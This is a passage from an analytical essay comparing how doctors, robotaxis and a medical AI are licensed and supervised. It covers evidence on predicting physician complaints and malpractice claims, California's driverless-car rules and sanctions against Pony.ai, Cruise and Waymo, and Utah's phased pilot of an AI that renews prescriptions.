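Some of the best evidence on medical exams comes from Canada, which regulates doctors in much the same way. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. In this exam, candidates see people playing patients, and trained doctors grade the candidates. By 2005, regulators had upheld 696 complaints against the doctors in the study, and 17.1% of them had at least one upheld complaint.

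Doctors who scored in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, against 2.51 in the top quarter. The gap was 52% after the researchers adjusted for sex, specialty, province and country of training. Examiners scored communication in only three or four of the clinical exam's 20 cases, so the scores were unreliable and the true relationship is probably stronger. The clinical exam's scores for gathering information and solving problems had no relationship with complaints. In the written exam, questions about critical decisions, where a mistake could affect the patient, predicted complaints better than multiple-choice questions did.

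A medical exam can predict some later problems, but not well enough to determine who should practise. Doctors in the bottom quarter of communication scores received 236 of the 696 upheld complaints, so about two thirds concerned doctors with better scores. At least 617 of the 853 doctors in the bottom quarter had no upheld complaint. The United States added its own clinical skills exam in 2004 and dropped it in 2021.

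Conduct in medical school seems to be a better guide to later discipline than exam scores. *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues, 2005) compared 235 graduates of three American medical schools who were later disciplined by state boards with 469 graduates of the same schools and years who were not. The researchers who collected data from the student files did not know which doctors had been disciplined. The files showed unprofessional behaviour by 39.1% of the disciplined doctors and 19.2% of the others. After adjustment for grades, admission test scores, sex and specialty, students with such a record had three times the odds of later discipline.

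The odds of discipline were 8.5 times as high for students whose files repeatedly described irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance at clinic. Only 24 students were in that group, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 40. Scores on the first part of the licensing exam did not predict discipline after adjustment, but they were missing for many doctors.

Conduct may predict discipline partly because boards often punish doctors for their conduct. Papadakis and colleagues classed 74% of the violations as unprofessional behaviour, most often involving alcohol or drugs, though they also put negligence in that category. Boards also act on poor care, which the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* lists as the leading cause of adverse actions that year.

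A medical school still couldn't use these warnings to decide whom to expel. Suppose that boards eventually discipline 50 of every 1,000 graduates. If the study's percentages hold, 20 of those 50 behaved unprofessionally as students, but so did 182 of the other 950. A school that expelled all 202 would expel about nine students who would never face discipline for every one who would. The warnings are more useful for deciding whom to supervise closely, as Papadakis and colleagues imply when they call for better monitoring and feedback. Similarly, the driving instructors in West and Hall's study had noticed something about their learners that the test missed, but had no way to act on it.

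The disciplined doctors were 44 on average when a board acted, so the warning signs had often been on file for more than 15 years. New drivers are most dangerous in the first months after the test, but a doctor's failures, or at least the official response to them, can come much later.

### Doctors with repeated claims

Studdert, Bismark and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims*, found that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of the malpractice claims paid from 2005 to 2014. These were the doctors with two or more paid claims. Most doctors had none in that decade, and 84% of those who had any had only one. When claims are this rare, a small group will account for a good share of them even if they fall on doctors at random.

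Hyman, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Past and Future Paid Medical Malpractice Claims*, tested whether chance could explain the pattern. They counted paid claims against 881,876 doctors in two consecutive five-year periods.

| Paid claims, 2009–2013 | Doctors | Doctors with a paid claim, 2014–2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 841,961 | 27,925 | 3.3% |
| One | 34,512 | 4,276 | 12.4% |
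| Two | 4,189 | 939 | 22.4% |
| Three or more | 1,214 | 449 | 37.0% |

They also ran 10,000 simulations in which claims hit doctors at random, at each state's usual rate. In the simulations, an average of 979 doctors had two or more claims in the second period, compared with 4,129 in reality. So past claims carry information, even though doctors often attribute a single claim to bad luck.

Specialty explains some of this, since surgeons face more claims than psychiatrists throughout their careers. But in Illinois, where the researchers had data on specialty, an earlier claim raised the risk three- to fourfold within both the high-risk and the lower-risk group. Repeat claims were no more common in the 19 states that publish doctors' payments, which is evidence against the idea that lawyers target doctors who have paid before. Some doctors may also take on riskier patients. Boodman (2016) reports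 that Studdert conceded this but thought it could not explain the whole pattern, and that he considered substandard care the obvious candidate for the rest.

The table also shows the limits of acting on past claims. Of the doctors who had a paid claim in the second period, 83% had none in the first. If boards had removed every doctor with three or more claims, they would have removed 449 who went on to have another and 765 who did not. More than 33,000 other doctors would still have had a claim.

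Most harm never leads to a paid claim. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* cites a government estimate that hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered 59,000 preventable adverse events in October 2008 alone. Patients of every age received only 66,426 malpractice payments in the decade that Studdert and colleagues studied. The two figures are not directly comparable, because most of the payments concerned death or serious injury and many adverse events are milder. Even so, a doctor can make many mistakes that never reach her claims record.

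### State boards

Some medical boards use a rule similar to penalty points, opening an investigation when a doctor reaches a set number of malpractice settlements within a set time, according to FSMB. But Oshel and Steinbrook, who work with the consumer group Public Citizen, report that 9,837 doctors nationally had five or more malpractice payments on record by the end of 2023, and that 75% of them had never faced any board action.

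FSMB warns that payments are not always a reliable measure of competence, because an insurer may settle a weak claim without asking the doctor. Only 3% of the paid claims in Studdert's data ended in a court verdict for the patient. But Hyman and colleagues cite earlier research finding that a substantial majority of paid claims reflect probable negligence, and it is hard to explain five paid claims against one doctor by an insurer's caution. Oshel and Steinbrook also report that boards had taken action against only 54.1% of the 933 doctors whom hospitals and similar bodies had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, which is even harder to excuse.

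Boards have also become less active. Oshel and Steinbrook counted the actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions. The total fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023, though the pandemic may have disrupted boards' work in some of those years. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025) reports 1,082,187 licensed doctors in 2024, 27% more than in 2010.

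States discipline doctors at very different rates. From 2021 to 2023, Ohio's medical board took 1.82 serious disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think Ohio's doctors are eleven times worse, so they attribute the gap to the boards. HealthLeaders reports that FSMB's president has cautioned against ranking boards at all, because they differ so much in money, staff, autonomy and legal powers. That is a fair defence of Indiana's officials, but it also means that a dangerous doctor's chance of losing her licence depends heavily on where she works. Nobody knows the right rate, and even Ohio's may be too low.

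Some of the variation may come from poor records. The federal data that Oshel and Steinbrook used contain no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, but the Pennsylvania Department of State lists five revocations and 17 suspensions by the board that year. Some of these may concern other professionals whom the board licenses, but if any concern doctors, the federal records are incomplete. In 2025 the board opened 3,678 cases, revoked one licence and suspended 20, and 28 licence holders gave theirs up voluntarily.

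### The National Practitioner Data Bank

Other states and hospitals rely on the federal records, so gaps in them matter. Each state issues its own medical licence, so a doctor who got into trouble in one state could once move to another without disclosing it. Congress passed a law in 1986 to prevent this, which led to the National Practitioner Data Bank. The Data Bank began collecting reports in September 1990. Licensing boards must report disciplinary actions to it, hospitals must report restrictions on a doctor's privileges, and insurers must report malpractice payments. A hospital must check the Data Bank before it appoints a doctor and at least every two years after that.

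No federal law requires licensing boards to check for reports about doctors. A board can pay $2.50 per doctor per year to receive any new report within 24 hours, but in 2023, 32 boards had not enrolled any doctors in this service. Seven of those boards made no individual enquiries either. New Jersey and Texas have since made checks compulsory for their boards.

FSMB runs a separate alert service that tells a board within 24 hours when another state disciplines one of its doctors. Boards do act on this kind of information. Of the 33 orders in the Texas Medical Board's *TMB Disciplines 33 Physicians at March Meeting* (2025), 12 followed peer review or another state's action. In September 2026, Iowa put a doctor on probation and restricted her prescribing. Less than two months later, the Maryland Board of Physicians reprimanded the same doctor, barred her from prescribing controlled drugs in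 Maryland, and put her on probation for as long as Iowa's probation lasts.

Some failures never enter the Data Bank. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* explains that an insurer has to report a payment only if an organisation makes it on behalf of an individual, in response to a written demand for money based on a complaint about care. Oshel and Steinbrook describe how people get around these conditions. In the "corporate shield", the parties settle in the name of the hospital or company, so no doctor's name goes into the record. This gap is wide now that 74% of American doctors are employees, according to *Advancing Medical Regulation*. Some insurers also encourage patients not to put their demand in writing. Hospitals can avoid reporting a doctor by letting her resign just before an investigation starts.

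Patients can't look up a doctor in the Data Bank, because its reports on individuals are confidential by law. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, has long opposed opening it to the public.

### Malpractice premiums

American malpractice insurers usually base a doctor's premiums mainly on her specialty and location, and much less on her own record. This limits how much they can pressure a doctor whom the board has not disciplined by charging her more.

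One reason is that most doctors' records are of little help in predicting claims. By Hyman and colleagues' figures, a doctor with no paid claims in five years has a 3.3% chance of one in the next five, compared with an average of 3.8%. That would justify only a small discount. Specialty matters far more. Among doctors who have already had a paid claim, neurosurgeons are four times as likely as psychiatrists to have another. Claim rates also vary widely between states. And because a claim can take years to settle, a premium based on claims would partly reflect how the doctor practised long ago.

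An accurate price would be very high for the few doctors who do have recent claims. Payments averaged $371,054, according to Stanford Law School's *Small Share of Physicians Account for Bulk of Malpractice Claims* (2016). Combining that average with the rates in the table, and counting at most one claim per doctor, gives an expected cost of about $2,500 a year for a doctor with no recent claims and $9,200 for a doctor with one. This ignores legal costs and differences between specialties, but it suggests that a single claim could justify nearly quadrupling the premium. By comparison, the French scale raises a driver's premium by 25% after an accident.

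As a result, a careful surgeon pays about as much for insurance as a careless one in the same city, and neither would save much by taking more care. Lawsuits still deter carelessness to some extent, because a lawsuit takes up a doctor's time and hurts her reputation, and a reported payment stays on her record. When a hospital employs the doctor, it typically pays for her insurance, so it has a stronger financial reason than she does to look for dangerous practice.

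Studdert and his co-authors wrote that, in their experience, few institutions that handle many claims know how those claims are distributed among their doctors, and fewer still intervene with the doctors most at risk of claims. Studdert expects insurers and hospitals to be very interested in an accurate way to predict claims, but he worries about how they would use it, because a hospital that dismisses a high-risk doctor may just make her "someone else's problem".

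### Supervision before the licence, discipline after it

American medicine fits poorly with the idea that a limited exam is acceptable because of later feedback. Medical boards have never acted against most doctors with five or more malpractice payments, yet patients still trust doctors in general. That may be partly because patients cannot see the records, but they also have a better reason to trust doctors, since other doctors watched each new doctor work for years before she practised alone.

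This suggests that close observation before independence can make up for weak feedback after it. A driver's mistakes often come to light within months, so licensing drivers early leaves relatively little time for problems to go unnoticed. A doctor's mistakes may not lead to a sanction for decades, so it makes sense to do more of the checking before doctors practise independently. The comparison does not prove that residency is what keeps patients safe. Doctors would need long training anyway, and because almost every American doctor completes a residency, researchers have no comparison group for measuring how much harm it prevents.

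Medicine also shows that collecting evidence of failure doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Britain's six-point rule for new drivers is automatic, but a medical board has to investigate, hold a hearing and decide. The board also knows that revoking a license may end a career that took more than a decade to prepare for and leave patients without a doctor. Hyman and colleagues recommend smaller steps that a board or hospital could take sooner. The board or hospital would offer voluntary training after one paid claim and consider closer supervision after three, or after two in a low-risk specialty. Under closer supervision, an established doctor with a poor record would have some of the same oversight she had as a resident.

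## Robotaxis in California

California's system for licensing driverless cars is probably the closest AI equivalent of the human driving licence. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also licenses human drivers, runs the system. It requires trial stages and insurance, and it can restrict or withdraw permission. Police can issue notices for traffic violations.

Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the licence holder is the manufacturer, which has one permit for its whole fleet. The permit sets the operating domain, including the areas, types of road and hours, and lists the vehicle models it covers. The manufacturer must show that it can pay for deaths, injuries and damage its cars cause, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. A manufacturer that insures itself bears the full cost of a crash, but has no outside insurer to raise its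 premium afterwards. To charge passengers, a manufacturer also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission.

California has allowed companies to test autonomous vehicles on public roads under a 2012 law, and has allowed vehicles with no driver since April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. By June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver. Only three companies, including Waymo and Cruise, had ever received a permit to deploy vehicles without a driver. Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in California by September 2025.

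### From test driver to paying passengers

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted its biggest changes to its autonomous vehicle rules since 2018. A company must now test with a trained driver at the wheel, then with nobody in the driver's seat, before it can apply for deployment, which includes carrying paying passengers. The old rules did not require companies to follow this order. For light vehicles (up to 10,000 pounds), each testing stage now requires 50,000 miles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

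If a vehicle drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three can be used to exclude only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles, some 32 times the human rate, with 95% confidence. California does not require the 50,000 miles to be crash-free, although the company must report any crashes.

The first stage resembles a medical residency more than a new driver's probation, because a qualified person watches the system work and can take over. Self-driving heavy trucks, which the old rules banned from the road, must drive 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of them in other states. Teamsters California (2026), a trade union body, has sued to have the truck-testing rules repealed, arguing that the DMV's process for adopting them was fundamentally flawed.

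The company must also submit a safety case. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The DMV may consult outside experts to review the argument. The deployment rules don't include a driving test by a state examiner, so the DMV relies on the miles the company's vehicles have driven, its documents and its own certification that the vehicles are safe. A short drive with an examiner would add little, because she could infer much less from it about the system than she could about a person.

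A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The company must apply again before it adds a new area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, changes its hours, adds a vehicle model, or drops a restriction such as avoiding fog. For a light vehicle, each of these applications requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. A new version of the driving software is not on the list of changes that require an application.

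### Traffic notices without points

In 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in front of them, but there was nobody to ticket. A DMV spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in the report *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, that existing law required officers to cite a licensed person, and a driverless car has no such person in it.

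Since 1 July 2026, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The officer confirms that the automated system was driving and records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's licence plate. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, or may give it to a manufacturer's representative who comes to the scene. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. If the officer thinks the car's behaviour could have injured someone, she can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. A manufacturer that misses either deadline can lose its permit, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

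After a traffic stop, the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation. The California State Assembly's paper points out that police have no clear way to check whether it has. If there was no stop, for example because the officer only saw the car drive past, the regulations require the officer to send the DMV a copy directly.

The notice carries no fine, so a company may pay nothing when its robotaxi runs a red light. The company can also contest the notice, which creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, under the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025). But San Francisco does fine robotaxi companies for illegal parking. Waymo received 4,178 parking tickets there in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, with fines totaling nearly $1 million, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

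Unlike penalty points, the notices also don't add up to an automatic penalty. The DMV reviews each one and decides what the company should fix. Repeated or severe violations can lead to increasingly strict enforcement, up to loss of the permit, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. But the rules don't set a number of notices that triggers this, so the DMV has about as much discretion as a medical board.

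A fixed points limit would not work for a fleet. Suppose a company's cars drive 3 million miles a month and receive one notice for every 100,000 miles, or 30 notices a month. If each notice were worth three points, as a British speeding offence usually is, the company would reach 12 points in about four days. A person who drove 10,000 miles a year and offended at the same rate would get three points once a decade. A fair threshold for fleets would therefore have to be a rate, such as notices per million miles. The DMV receives both the notices and the mileage, so it could calculate this rate, but nobody has said what rate would be too high.

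There seems to be no public count yet of the notices issued since July. If one is published, a low number could mean either that the cars rarely break the law or that officers rarely take the time to issue a notice that brings no fine.

### Smaller sanctions and more data

Before April 2026, the only formal sanctions the DMV had were suspending or revoking a permit, and it seldom used them. It can now also order:

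- a smaller fleet in a given area
- a smaller operating domain, for example one that excludes certain roads or weather
- shorter operating hours
- a test driver or support worker on board

The last of these sends a company back to an earlier stage, much as a British driver who loses her licence in her first two years becomes a learner again. The DMV can impose any of them immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that a severe injury is substantially likely if the DMV waits to finish its investigation. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company has to submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

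Local emergency officials have a narrower power. They can tell a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company must pass that instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

The new rules also require companies to report much more about how their vehicles perform:

| What the company reports | During testing | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Yes, in the federal format | Yes, in the federal format |
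| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures | Monthly, for tests with a driver | Quarterly |
| Vehicles stuck in a traffic lane | Monthly, for tests without a driver | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |
| Police notices | Within 72 or 24 hours | Within 72 or 24 hours |

Reports of stuck vehicles give the DMV a record of stoppages that it had been learning about only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes.

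Hard-braking reports are the closest thing in the table to a record of near misses. A company must report when a car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Koopman and Wagner wanted developers to track early signs of trouble most closely after launch, when the cars meet far more people, but California collects these reports only during testing. The DMV can still ask a deployed company about a particular incident if it learns of it some other way, such as from an online video.

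### Pony.ai and Cruise

The DMV had taken action against only two companies before Waymo. The first was Pony.ai, after one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Small rounding differences in the software had caused a diagnostic check to wrongly flag the car's estimate of its position as incorrect. The driving system shut down, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

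The DMV quickly withdrew Pony.ai's permission to test without a driver. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, treated the fault as a safety defect, which led to a recall of three vehicles. The regulator accepted the fix Pony.ai had already made to its code. Pony.ai later lost its permission to test with drivers too, because of violations involving the drivers, and regained it by the end of 2022. It has since moved its operations out of California.

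A car hit a sign, the authorities took it off the road, and the company found and fixed the cause. Licensing is meant to provide this kind of feedback. But a road test would have been very unlikely to reveal the fault, which arose from what the Assembly's paper calls a confluence of rare errors.

In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the service down and had no lesser sanction to impose, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

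On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing its video before the part that showed the dragging, and withdrew the company's permission to operate without a driver. The Assembly's paper calls this both a revocation and a suspension. The DMV's order of 24 October 2023 was a suspension, so Cruise could have applied to have its permits reinstated. It never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding the service.

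Halving the fleet could at best have halved the chance that a Cruise car would meet such a situation, and it did not change how the car would respond. The DMV also had trouble finding out what had happened, because Cruise held the evidence. A human driver can lie to the police too, but she rarely controls the only good recording. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can act against a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in any report. Deployed cars must also store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That requirement would not necessarily cover the dragging that Cruise left out, since it came after the first impact.

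### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides on them in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It paused those rides in May 2026 because its cars had been entering construction zones. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. The company's filing described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Freeway service resumed later in the year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

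The fix did not last. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo car tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

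On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an imminent hazard to the public, including construction workers. The ban covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It still tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car and continues its service on city streets.

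The new sanctions let the DMV remove only the part of the operating domain where the cars were failing. Under the old rules, it would have had to choose between suspending the whole service and negotiating, as it did with Cruise. The DMV also acted before any of the closed-lane incidents involved a collision or an injury, according to Waymo. This was fast compared with human licensing, where American medical boards have often taken no action against doctors with five malpractice payments.

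The ban is also easier to enforce than a driver's suspension, which many drivers ignore. Waymo can remove freeways from all its cars' routes, and it would be obvious if it hadn't.

The months before the ban are less reassuring. Between the June recall and the November order, Waymo seems to have decided for itself that its cars were ready to return to freeways. The incidents that followed may not have appeared in the DMV's routine data, because a car that enters a closed lane and then drives on has neither crashed nor got stuck. Unless an officer wrote a notice or somebody posted a video, the DMV might have had no reason to ask about them.

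On 30 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police gave them hand signals to do so, and Waymo has not yet found a fix. Waymo had used police hand signals as an example of what newer AI models could help its cars understand. As worded, the rules let the DMV immediately suspend a permit for any car with an open recall of its driving system, so it could now take Waymo's whole California fleet off the road. That would be hard to justify if the cars are as much safer than human drivers as Waymo reports.

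### What the crash record measures

Waymo says its driverless cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven vehicles. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, a study of 56.7 million miles of driving. They counted every Waymo crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divided the total by the miles the cars had driven with no human at the wheel. For the human rate, they used police crash records and mileage estimates from the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drive most.

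Federal research suggests that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers also raised the human rate to account for the missing ones. If Waymo's latest figure includes the same correction, removing it would reduce the advantage from 82% to about 74%, which is still a large difference.

Other limits matter more for licensing. That paper's comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways. Its human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a fair measure of the driving that robotaxis replace but a lower standard than a sober driver in a new car. Waymo chose the method and did the analysis itself, although an independent study also found that its cars crash far less often than human drivers.

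The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible, because Waymo's cars can be far safer than people on average and still fail at something that almost any licensed driver would get right, such as stopping for a police officer. Sifakis warned about this kind of inconsistency, and the cars' good record in ordinary traffic was evidently poor evidence that they would stay out of an area marked off by cones. The incursions caused no injuries, so a regulator who looked only at injury figures would have seen no reason to act.

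### Graduated licensing for software

California's stages, and its extra applications for new areas and roads, amount to graduated licensing. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2015), Sivak and Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued that the reasoning behind graduated licensing does not apply to self-driving cars. Young drivers start in easier conditions because they improve with practice and age. A self-driving car either has the hardware and software to handle a situation or it doesn't. A car that can't recognise a flooded road won't learn to by driving on dry ones. They made an exception for a manufacturer that chooses to keep its cars out of certain conditions until it has better hardware or software.

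Robotaxi companies now work largely within that exception. An individual car may not learn from its day on the road, but the company can use what went wrong to improve the next version for every car. After the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo updated its fleet to handle dark traffic signals better. A fleet gains experience in this way, so it makes sense to let it gain some before it takes on harder conditions.

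Graduated licensing also has benefits that don't depend on the driver learning. It seems to work for American teenagers mainly by keeping them out of dangerous situations, and keeping a robotaxi off freeways protects people in the same way. The early stages also give the regulator time to learn about the system, even if the system stays the same.

But the freeway ban shows that Sivak and Schoettle were partly right. Waymo's cars had years of freeway experience and still drove into closed lanes. Time on city streets won't teach them to recognise a closure unless Waymo changes the software, so a restriction of fixed length would achieve little. California's rules sensibly end a restriction when the company has shown that it has fixed the problem, rather than after a set period like the two-year probation that new British drivers serve regardless of what they learn.

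Updates also create a problem that human licensing doesn't have. A robotaxi may be running software several versions newer than the one its company had when it received the permit, and each new version could introduce faults as well as remove them. California requires companies to certify that they will provide updates at least once a year, or as needed for safety, but it doesn't require a new application for them.

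The state could require another 50,000 test miles for every major update. Waymo could finish those in a day with 500 cars driving 100 miles each, though it would need 500 human drivers to supervise the cars. By the rule of three, the test would still detect only a version that had become far worse. A longer test could detect smaller declines but would delay every major update, including safety fixes.

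An easier option would be to track each version's record on the road. When the DMV investigates an incident, it can already ask which software version the car was running. But its rules don't require companies to break down their mileage by version, so it can't routinely calculate whether failures have become more common since the last update.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain passed a broader law, the Automated Vehicles Act, in May 2024. The government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and a company will be answerable for how each one drives. A separate licence will cover operators of services in which nobody on board is responsible for the driving. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that California's rules lack. This is more demanding than matching the average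 for all human drivers, which includes crashes by careless and drunk drivers.

The Act also goes further than California on feedback. Regulators will be able to fine companies as well as suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report every year. Specialist inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. A company should have less reason to hide a video from an investigator who is not trying to punish it, although other officials could still punish it.

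Most of this still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, and that the full system would take effect in the second half of 2027.

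## An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying out a medical AI, made by the company Doctronic, that handles patients' requests to renew existing prescriptions. The law normally reserves this task for licensed clinicians. The state announced the programme on 6 January 2026, although Fortune (2026) dates its start to December. The programme operates under an agreement between Doctronic, the state's Division of Professional Licensing, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time. The agreement covers only prescription renewals and does not license Doctronic to practise medicine.

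A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The system can renew about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but not controlled substances or injections. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

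The agreement required no exam like the one doctors take. As evidence of the system's ability, Doctronic cited a study, co-written by its two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are about diagnosing new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an old drug still suits a patient whose kidneys or other medicines may have changed since a doctor chose it. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, found the pre-launch evidence thin. Mello is a Stanford health law professor who also sits on the network of experts that advises Utah's AI office.

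### Three phases

The state published the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Its Schedule B sets out how supervision loosens:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
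| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some press accounts differ from Schedule B. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but Schedule B introduces sampling only in phase three. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reports that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the figure in Schedule B as signed was 250 patients in total.

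The state has since changed that rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once it has reached 250 filled prescriptions and the office has approved the move. This makes the probation much longer. If the new groups match the original drug list, which has at least nine classes, physicians must check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group leaves phase one. Routine blood-pressure renewals also no longer count towards letting the system renew blood thinners unsupervised.

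Phase three would catch common errors but miss many rare ones. Suppose the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are wrong. If physicians review a random 10%, there is a 35% chance they see none of the ten. If they review 5%, the chance is 60%. But Schedule B adds other checks. A second AI model reviews every conversation, the pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

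### Reports, complaints and withdrawal

Every month, Doctronic must report to the office how many requests its system approved and denied, how many of these a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report must also cover complaints and include excerpts from a random sample of conversations. The law requires the office to audit companies in its programme, and the office can demand a plan to fix any breach.

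Patients can also complain to the state directly. Before the system discusses a prescription, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with an AI and give them the office's phone number or web address, which is more than most patients learn about how to report a doctor.

The agreement is weaker at catching harm that nobody connects to the renewal. Doctronic must report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but if a patient on a wrongly renewed blood thinner goes to hospital with a bleed, the hospital may never tell the company.

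Ending the agreement is simpler than disciplining a doctor. Either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time and for any reason, so the state needs no hearing or proof of harm. Doctronic could leave before an investigation, as a doctor can by resigning, but it would still have to give the state a final report within 30 days covering any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints.

### The first five months

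In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommendation agreed with it 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

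Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended about 72 renewals. The first physician accepted 66 of these and questioned six, and the second accepted four of the six. The system escalated the other 28 requests, and about 19 of these escalations were warranted and nine were not.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who are qualified to judge a renewal but work for a company that wants its system to reach phase two. The 97% figure is also biased upward. The second physician looked only at cases that the first had doubts about, so a second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. A fairer test would also send second physicians some of the renewals that the first had accepted.

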